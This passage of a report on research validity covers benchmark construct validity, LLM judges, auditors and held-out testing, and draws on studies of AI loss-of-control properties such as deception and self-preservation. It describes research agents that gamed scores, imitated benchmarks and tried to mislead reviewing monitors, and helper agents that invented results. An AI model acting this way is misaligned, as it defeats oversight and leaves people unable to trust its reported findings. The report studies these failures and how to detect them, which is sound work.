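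With this approach, a flawed measure can still support a modest claim. A score can even be useful when nobody knows what it measures. If scores on the 500-question test predicted how rarely a model misleads customers, a company could use them to make that prediction without defining honesty. It would have to check that the scores still predicted this after an agent had optimized them, since optimization might raise the scores without changing how the model treats customers.

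### The evidence on loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) applies these standards to 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of control. Loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Some studies covered more than one property, so the review contains 25 assessments.

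Three of the researchers rated each assessment's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. Evidence with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the property counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the evidence supported it. If most were "reasonable", it counted as highly plausible or highly implausible. The researchers then combined the results for each property and tested how the verdicts would change with stricter or more lenient raters.

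| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning an unintended goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
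| Reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

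Seven of the 25 assessments were rated "reasonable" for construct validity, and none were for external validity. Only one assessment had mostly "reasonable" ratings, and its evidence was against situational awareness.

Tests of self-preservation and situational awareness have construct validity problems similar to those of the honesty test. In one study of self-preservation, a model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing something harmful, so a model that chose the harmful action may have been solving the problem it was given rather than acting to preserve itself. In tests of situational awareness, a model may recognize an evaluation because it has memorized a public benchmark. Scores on one such test also correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, so the test may partly measure general ability.

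"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A badly designed test for deception gives little evidence either way about whether a model deceives. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its verdict on situational awareness should not be applied to models from late 2026. The researchers chose influential studies, and this selection probably favoured striking positive results. The table shows how much the verdicts depend on the raters. Only strategic deception is at least weakly plausible in all three columns.

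### Concepts that nobody has settled

Some researchers may object that words like "honesty" and "deception" have no agreed meaning for AI systems, so nobody can validate a measure of them. Some evidence supports this view. Uuk and colleagues thought the usual definition of goal misgeneralization combined several different failures. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation between two bias benchmarks doesn't show whether one of them is bad or whether bias has several unrelated parts.

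Cronbach and Meehl answered a similar objection in psychology with the history of temperature. People began with the vague idea that some things feel hotter than others. Readings from a column of mercury roughly matched touch but were more consistent, and they revealed regularities such as stable melting points. Physicists later explained why mercury expands, and touch became a minor and unreliable guide. The measure and the concept improved together, without anyone first agreeing on a final definition.

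This answer does not excuse every vague claim. Cronbach and Meehl held that someone whose predictions keep failing must give up the claim that the test measures the concept. They also required enough agreement about what the concept means for others to judge the evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for physical attacks and another includes hidden hostility, the same result can persuade the first that a test doesn't work and the second that it does.

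Temperature is also a favourable example because it turned out to be a single quantity with a good theory behind it, whereas honesty in language models may turn out to be several things. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI research still lacks an explicit map of how its concepts relate to each other and to observable behaviour. But narrower concepts can already pass a test. Benchmark designers introduced "over-refusal", the tendency to reject harmless requests, as distinct from refusing harmful ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to reject more harmless ones, as the designers would have expected. An unsettled concept is therefore a reason for an agent to make a narrower claim, but a broad claim still needs to be checked.

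### Language models as measuring instruments

Agents often use a language model to measure qualities such as the honesty of an answer or the tone of a document. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested whether the choice of model matters. They gave seven models from different developers the transcripts of 1,946 calls in which large American companies answered analysts' questions. Each model scored every call on 13 measures, using the same definitions, scales and instructions.

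The rank correlation between two models averaged only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity. On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32% from disagreements specific to particular calls.

In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of zero. Since both models picked up the tariff discussion, the difference in their scores came from what each counted as political risk.

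A more precise definition did not solve the problem. For one measure, the models had to count specific items such as names and dates, then divide by the number of words. This measure had the lowest agreement, with a correlation of 0.23, largely because the models miscounted the words. Some reported about a tenth of the true number, and one reported more than twice the true number. Substituting the correct word count raised the correlation to 0.47. An agent should use code, not a language model, for any part of a score that code can compute.

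These differences can change a study's conclusion. When Boustanifar and Mansouri related each model's scores to the companies' stock returns, the estimated effect of climate risk ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 and was statistically significant for only one of the seven models. The models' stated confidence did not help identify the dependable scores. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, the correlation between their scores fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48.

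Averaging several models helps to rank texts. If *T* is the share of variation that the models agree on, *R* the share from their reactions to particular texts, and *n* the number of models, then:

reliability of the ranking = *T* ÷ (*T* + *R* ÷ *n*)

With the average shares above, this is 0.52 for one model and 0.88 for seven. Averaging improves the reliability of score levels less, because the average still depends on how lenient or strict the models in the group are. In the study, ten of the 13 measures reached a reliability of 0.80 for rankings, but only five did for levels.

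Models that agree may share a mistake, so their agreement does not establish validity. The models agreed closely on sentiment, but their average score correlated only 0.29 with an established measure based on counting positive and negative words. The word count may be the worse measure, so the low correlation does not show that the models are wrong.

The seven models were inexpensive ones from 2025, and the choice of model evidently still matters. On a sample of 250 calls, newer OpenAI and Google models agreed with each other more than their predecessors did, with agreement rising from 0.68 to 0.73 on how clearly managers answered and from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting task.

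### A judge that favours one method

An agent that compares two methods with the same judge avoids some of this problem. If the judge adds five points to every score, the gap between the methods stays the same. But the comparison can still be wrong if the judge makes different mistakes for each method.

Suppose that 60% of answers are honest under both methods, and that the judge correctly accepts 95% of the honest ones. Method A produces a more confident style, so the judge also accepts 20% of A's dishonest answers but only 5% of B's. The scores are:

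- Method A: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20% = 65%
- Method B: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 5% = 59%

The agent would report a six-point improvement in honesty that does not exist. The judge would still agree with a perfect human marker on 92% of answers overall, a rate many researchers would consider excellent.

The auditor can find this fault by having people label a random sample of answers from each method without knowing which method produced them. The labels give the judge's error rates for each method, and the auditor can then correct each score:

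true rate = (judge's score − share of dishonest answers accepted) ÷ (share of honest answers accepted − share of dishonest answers accepted)

This gives (65 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) for method A and (59 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5) for method B, and both equal 60%. The correction needs a large labelled sample. With 100 labelled answers from method A, about 40 would be dishonest. Estimating from those 40 how often the judge accepts dishonest answers would by itself give the corrected score a standard error of more than three points, which is too large to settle a gap of five or six points.

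Human labels also can't be better than the definition the labelers use. If two people often disagree about whether an answer is honest, the auditor should clarify the definition before blaming the judge. Comparisons between judges and human labels seem to be rare for research agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared verdicts on the integrity of agents' papers with blinded human labels, claim by claim.

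### Checking the honesty claim

The dated plan should include a definition of the construct, written before scoring begins. For the honesty example, the definition should cover whether an honest mistake counts against a model and whether a model may decline to answer. A person should write or approve the definition.

The auditor then needs several measures that work in different ways. The auditor can give the ten trained copies a test of lying under pressure and an ordinary knowledge test without training anything new. If method A leads by five points on the knowledge test and not at all under pressure, the original gap probably came from knowledge. If it leads only under pressure, the case that the gap reflects honesty is much stronger. At least one of the measures should not use a language model as judge, since tests with such judges can agree for that reason alone.

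For a very broad concept, it may help to measure the parts separately. *Holonic Science* proposes this for benchmarks of research agents, and its prototype tests whether an agent attributes claims correctly, which is one part of writing a literature review. Scores for the parts are easier to interpret, but an agent could do well on each part and still write a poor review.

If the auditor has only the original test, the agent should narrow its claim to factual accuracy and remove "honest" from the title.

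## External validity: whether the result holds elsewhere

Suppose the agent in the honesty example accepts that correction and claims only that method A makes models more accurate. The question of external validity is then whether method A does this for any model other than the one the agent trained.

### Units, treatments, outcomes and settings

Shadish, Cook and Campbell ask whether a causal relationship holds across changes in a study's units (the people or things that receive the treatment), treatments, outcomes and settings. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure in German patients. The drug may not do so in Mexico, where diets and working conditions differ, and a larger dose may not lower blood pressure further.

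The same four parts exist in an agent's experiment:

| Part | In the honesty example | What might differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Copies of one small model | Models from other developers |
| Treatments | The agent's own version of method A | Another team's version, or longer training |
| Outcomes | The score on 500 factual questions | Another accuracy test, or side effects on other abilities |
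| Settings | One training dataset at one scale | Other data, languages and scales |

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) traces most doubts about external validity to treatment effects that vary from case to case. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, express this idea as a formula for training experiments:

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

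Here ψ is the training recipe (the architecture, data, seeds and everything else the researcher controls), *a* is a change to it, and *y* is the outcome. The formula subtracts the average outcome without the change from the average outcome with it, which gives the effect for one recipe. External validity depends on how much this effect differs from the effect for the recipe the reader cares about.

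Testing more models shows how much the effect varies. Suppose the auditor repeats the comparison on six other models and finds gaps of 5, 1, 6, 4, 0 and 2 points. They average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.37. For six observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, so the intervals are:

- For the average gap across models of this kind: 3 ± 2.57 × 2.37 ÷ √6, or about 0.5 to 5.5 points.
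- For the gap on the next such model: 3 ± 2.57 × 2.37 × √(1 + 1/6), or about −3.6 to 9.6 points.

The agent could say that method A helps on average, but not that it will help with a given model. Both intervals are also valid only if the new models resemble the six, so the agent can't use them to predict the result for a model a hundred times larger.

### New samples, shifted samples and new tasks

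Held-out tests differ in how far they are from the data the agent worked with.

| Held-out test | Example | What a good result rules out | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same source | 500 more questions from the same question bank | Luck with the original questions | Whether the method exploits habits of that question bank |
| Shifted sample | Similar questions by other writers, on other subjects | Dependence on the original topics and wording | Whether the method works only on short questions |
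| New task | Summarising a document without adding errors | Dependence on the question-and-answer format | Tasks unlike either one |

An agent can learn patterns specific to one source of questions without seeing any test questions. If the correct answers in a question bank tend to be longer than the wrong ones, a method that favours long answers will do well on every new sample from that bank. Testing the method on a shifted sample, such as questions from a different source, would probably expose this.

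### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. They tested these methods on other benchmarks, in simulated conversations and on larger models.

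For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the result where the other four could build on it.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

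share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 23%. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

Before training, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" with its reasoning, training objective, data and settings. The system froze the text before any results existed and later posted it with the score, so the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. One monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or training data from a stronger model. Another monitor rejected code that differed materially from the mini-paper. Any edit to approved code required a new approval.

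The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The briefing did not name it, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading its data.

After the runs, another monitor scanned all 1,601 trajectories (the records of the agents' attempts, including their reasoning). It found cheating in 39, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded these. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some trajectories fell into more than one of these groups. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three among methods for the same failure, and none became a reported result.

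The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might miss more cheating by an agent that was.

### How far the methods transferred

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the original benchmarks, but on different material. For power seeking, they used unseen games from the same collection of text adventures. For hallucination, they used a different dataset, and for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model processes), they switched to tasks in which the model uses tools.

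They also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Scenarios, dataset or format | Better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri | Newly invented scenarios, with one, three or five turns | Safer on almost every failure and conversation length |
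| Larger models | 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters | The improvement remained |

The size of the benefit varied. In three-turn conversations, the Petri score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The larger models were also fairly small, at about 33 billion parameters (4.7 times 7 billion).

The evidence on side effects is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but the samples were so small that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which overstates these results. The paper's phrase, "largely preserving" capability, is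 more accurate.

### Why the held-out benchmark was a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods and a test set to measure the chosen one. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose which of the leading methods to try in Petri and on larger models by picking the one with the highest score on the held-out benchmark, so they call that benchmark a validation set. Because they picked the method for its high score, that score is likely to be slightly too high. Petri served as the test because nobody used it to choose between these methods.

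The success on all ten held-out benchmarks doesn't have this bias, because it is the result for whichever method led on the original benchmarks. The results for larger models may have a little of it because, although the models were new, the researchers measured the improvement on the same held-out benchmarks they had used to choose the methods.

In other experiments in the same paper, the agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than those in the main study. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This shows that an agent can improve a production-grade model's Petri score, but not that the improvement carries over to a different test.

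Chen and colleagues also used Petri to check whether better benchmark scores meant safer behaviour throughout the ranking. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 on Petri and the winner scored 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The methods still beat no training in this new setting, but there was little evidence that the winner beat an average method. With only four methods tested per failure, the researchers could not tell whether the benefit had levelled off or was still growing slowly.

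### Optimizing a single benchmark

The methods transferred much less well when agents worked on only one benchmark. A team that optimized for one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others it had not seen, its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three eight-agent teams a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When they tested each team's winning method on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

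All the teams worked on the right failure and their scores were genuine, so an auditor who checked only the original benchmark would have found nothing wrong. These experiments cover only two of the ten failures, but they are direct evidence that improving scores on several benchmarks together helped the main study's methods transfer.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas for addressing seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The study team implemented each one and trained the model with three seeds. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

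The agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure, but the human researchers could not see a result and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A second attempt might have fixed some of their ideas. Choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores also biases the agents' result upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison used the benchmarks the agents had been optimizing, so it doesn't show that the agents' advantage would carry over to new tests.

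Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages the proposals of six people. The summary also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human method. Depending on whether that means 20 percentage points or a fifth, the best human method closed somewhere between 62% and 71% of the gap.

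The study therefore shows that agents that can test and revise their methods outperform people who cannot, but it is weak evidence that the agents have better ideas. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so the starting idea may matter less than the repeated testing. Chen and colleagues and Anthropic both decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give people the same number of attempts as the agents, then score the best method from each group on a fresh test.

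The practical case for the agents is stronger. Each cost about $4 an hour in model usage, excluding GPUs, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

### Other methods that agents discovered

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether agents' discoveries work elsewhere.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of tests. The system rewrote its own code for eight days and kept seven improvements, which it selected using a mix of machine-learning, algorithm and agent-design tasks. The final version matched or beat the company's human-designed agent on four outside benchmarks. One was to improve a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. However, the weather benchmark was a single task with three seeds, and an earlier version of the agent beat the final one on two of the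 four benchmarks.

Smaller successes include a change of model or scale:

- In *SelfSearch* (2026), researchers evolved an agent's code with one language model and ran it with another. Success on software problems rose from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0% for two versions of the code, and in a second pairing from 75.0% to 79.2% and 76.7%. All four changes are positive, but some are small enough to be noise.
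- The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent run 700 experiments on training a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that its 20 improvements cut training time on a somewhat larger model, for a speed-up of 11%.
- The four agents in *Athanor* (2026) turned a raw 4-billion-parameter model into a general assistant. It scored 67.3 on the development tests, against 66.5 for the developer's own version, and 48.2 against 47.9 on held-out tests. The lead shrank, but the claim to have matched the developer's version held up.

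Agents' choices can also reverse when conditions change. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe an agent that tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, then moved to a larger model and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Three of its earlier choices now had the opposite effect:

| Choice | Effect on CIFAR-10, in points | Effect on CIFAR-100, in points |
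|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Softening the training labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| No longer skipping parts of the network at random | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The agent had carried its old settings over without comment and retested them only after a person told it to. The model and the dataset changed together, so the study can't show which change caused the reversals. The agent also never proposed repeating experiments with several seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise.

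In *DiscoGen* (2026), agents designed learning algorithms on some datasets, and the researchers tested the algorithms on others. Relative to a standard baseline, the algorithms did worse on the new datasets. Some failed because the agent had written the dimensions of the original data into the code.

An agent system can notice such a failure if it has an outside score to compare with. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, had a system improve a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition:

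| Round | Internal development score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the internal score jumped while the leaderboard score barely moved. The system stopped pursuing the internal score and made a little more progress on the leaderboard. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, but they had already told the system in its fixed instructions to trust the leaderboard over the internal score. The system also used the leaderboard to plan each round, which made the leaderboard a validation set, so the final score of 0.86 may be slightly too high.

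These studies show that agents' methods can transfer, but not how often they do. Most of the successes come from the systems' developers, who chose which tests to run and report.

### Checking a claim's limits

The agent or auditor should name the target setting before seeing any transfer results. For method A, the target might be "open-weight chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, answering factual questions in English". Otherwise, an agent could test ten settings and present the four that worked as its original target.

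The auditor should then choose tests that differ from the original in ways that matter for that target. Another multiple-choice benchmark adds little if the claim is about long conversations. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the dataset and scale behind each accepted result, and re-testing the most important results whenever either changes.

The tests should include the scale at which people will use the method. König and colleagues point out that small experiments alone can't establish whether a result extends to large models. Researchers have used small models to predict the training loss of models that took 1,000 times as much computing, but such predictions can fail when the training data changes. The predictions also can't cover an ability that appears only in models above a certain size.

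*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) uses a "Ladder of Scales", testing agents' designs at successively larger model sizes, from 14 million to 350 million parameters. This can reveal a trend, but extending the trend to larger models is still a guess. Suppose method A leads by 5 points at 1 billion parameters and 3 points at 10 billion. The lead could keep falling by 2 points with every tenfold increase in size and disappear at about 300 billion, or it could level off at 3 points. The two results fit both possibilities, so only a test near the target size can show which is right.

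Finally, the agent should state where the method should have no effect. *Unsatz* (2026) has a good design for testing this. Agents investigated one simulated world and wrote a program to describe it. Other agents then received that program and investigated two more worlds, one with the same mechanism and one without it. Across 35 studies, agents with the program solved the related world six times, and agents without it solved it four times. In the unrelated world, agents with the program never succeeded, and agents without it succeeded once. The differences are in the expected direction but far too small to demonstrate transfer.

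A suitable control for a method that makes a model resist jailbreaks is a set of harmless requests, which the model should still answer. In the single-benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues, some methods with high safety scores failed this check. One left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests.

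## Choosing the auditor and measuring its mistakes

An auditor can carry out every check described so far and still pass a bad finding or reject a good one. How often this happens depends on who audits and what they can read. The auditor is usually a fixed program, a language model, an expert in the subject or peer reviewers.

| Auditor | What it can check | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
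| Fixed program | Whether numbers, files and units agree | Errors that are consistent throughout the record | Almost nothing per run, once someone has written it |
| Language model | The paper, code and logs, and whether they fit together | Missing information, and mistakes it would make itself | From nothing to tens of dollars per paper |
| Domain expert with the full record | Whether the question, data and design make sense | Details buried in a large body of code | Days per paper |
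| Peer reviewer with the manuscript | Whether the argument is clear and plausible | Anything that appears only in the code or logs | Hours per paper |

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave a program and a language model the same reports with known faults. The program checks that every reported number matches its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The language model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. On faulty data, a program flagged 92 of 140 items and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so each caught faults that the other missed.

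Peer review is a weak check even on human papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. A developer can also submit many agent-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

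Reviewers can check more if they have the code, logs and raw outputs behind a paper. *FARS* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports 282 human reviews that compared claims in the system's papers with these records. The reviewers found code that didn't match the paper, untraceable numbers and nonexistent references. *FARS* says they caught such faults "reliably", but the faults they found don't show how many they missed.

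Language models may already be better than people at checking code, the most tedious part of this work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers surpassed them only in checking the code.

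### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues measured how much a project's logs and code help a language model detect four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the fault was present. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

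| Fault | Detected, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model flagged leaked test data more often when there was no leak than when there was one. The way the leaks were made may partly explain this. Leaks were rare in the original projects, so the researchers created them by editing the code and logs. If the text of the paper stayed the same, no auditor could have found the leak there. Real leaks can be just as invisible in a paper, so there is still good reason to require the record, but how much the record improves detection depends on how the researchers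 planted the faults.

The false alarms are a serious problem even with the full record, because an auditor would normally check a paper for all four faults. If the false alarms were independent, 23% of sound papers would pass all four checks (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73), and the other 77% would get at least one false alarm.

### Choosing a model and its instructions

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and the choice of model greatly affects how many errors are found. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve review systems. Told only to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models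 trained for reviewing found less than 3%.

Tools helped when the model needed to calculate. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code. Most of the twelve systems had false-alarm rates below 10%.

Several models together find more errors than one model alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An auditor can help a model catch omissions by giving it a list of what the paper and record should contain. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when several models review the same paper.

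Dong measured both detections and false alarms, using short programs that had passed their visible tests but might fail hidden ones. One reading by a language model caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. In a separate test on scientific code, Dong first presented each step to the auditor as part of a whole research problem, and the auditor sometimes flagged a step for not solving the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task to focus on the step, false alarms fell from 69% to 36%, but detection also fell, from 88% to 73%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the auditor's instructions.

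### When two judges disagree

A language model's verdicts can be consistent and still differ from another model's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 30 submissions from Into the Unknown that GPT-6-Astra had graded, and had Claude Opus 5.5 grade them again with the same instructions and criteria. Each judge nearly always gave the same verdict when it graded a submission more than once. But GPT-6-Astra passed six of the 30 on integrity, while Opus passed 12. They disagreed on eight submissions, and Opus was the more lenient judge on seven of those.

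| Developer of the agent | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6-Astra judging | Integrity criteria failed, Opus 5.5 judging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order. Compared with GPT-6-Astra, Opus was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic. That might be favouritism, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in 30 submissions. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the difference in models may not be the only reason they disagreed.

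Nobody has checked the disputed verdicts by hand, so we don't know which judge was more accurate. For now, a ranking of agents seems safer to use than a pass rate. Anyone who reports a pass rate should name the judge. Running the same judge again does not replace using a different one.

### A reviewer from another model family

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system in which one model does the research and another reviews it. By default the two models come from different families, typically Claude for the research and GPT for the review, because models with similar training may overlook the same mistakes. The reviewer receives the locations of the files rather than the researching model's summary, so it has to form its own view of the work.

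ARIS checks claims in three stages:

1. The reviewer inspects the evaluation code and outputs. It looks for faults such as an answer key that a model generated, or a reported number that matches no output file.
2. The system labels each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated. A claim that failed the first stage can't count as fully supported until someone fixes the problem.
3. A new session of the reviewer, with no memory of earlier discussions, compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw results. It also looks for problems such as a best seed presented as a typical one.

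There is little evidence that using a reviewer from another model family helps. In one overnight run, ARIS went through four rounds of review, removed claims that the evidence did not support, and raised the paper's internal review score from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. ARIS was revising the paper to satisfy the reviewer, so the higher score is weak evidence that the paper improved. Yang and colleagues say the run doesn't show that a reviewer from another family is better, and they leave a controlled comparison to future work. They also warn that repeated review can fit a paper to the reviewer's preferences.

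Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a controlled comparison on code, tutorials and presentation scripts rather than research papers. Song planted 150 errors in material that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

But the GPT-5.4 review alone had found 64, as many as the two Claude reviews together. In a comparison limited to 145 of the errors, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. So the improvement may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from another family, did no better than Claude.

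The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by keyword, and the error descriptions were in Korean. Most of Claude's reviews in this comparison were in English, while the other models wrote mostly in Korean. An auditor who can run two reviews still has good reason to use two capable models from different families, but shouldn't expect a large benefit.

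### Bad papers without bad faith

Kirgis and colleagues conducted the most demanding human review of agents' work, using a method they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave an agent the central question of a strong but unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. These authors had spent months on the question, and the agent could not have found their results online. The study used two NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when tabular data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use.

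The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents handled the engineering well, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the ideas too soon. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

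Yet the study team found no significant misrepresentation in the logs and code. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and each time the lead agent, which had been instructed to check their work, caught the error before the final draft. Of 11 collaborators surveyed before the runs, seven had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking.

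An auditor should therefore not treat a bad paper as evidence of a dishonest agent. A search for deception alone would have passed both papers, because their faults were in the choice of data and the reasoning. However, there were only two projects, and the team may have missed some misreports. Some members of the team also thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task. In the InnovationEval reruns, agents with a score to beat behaved worse.

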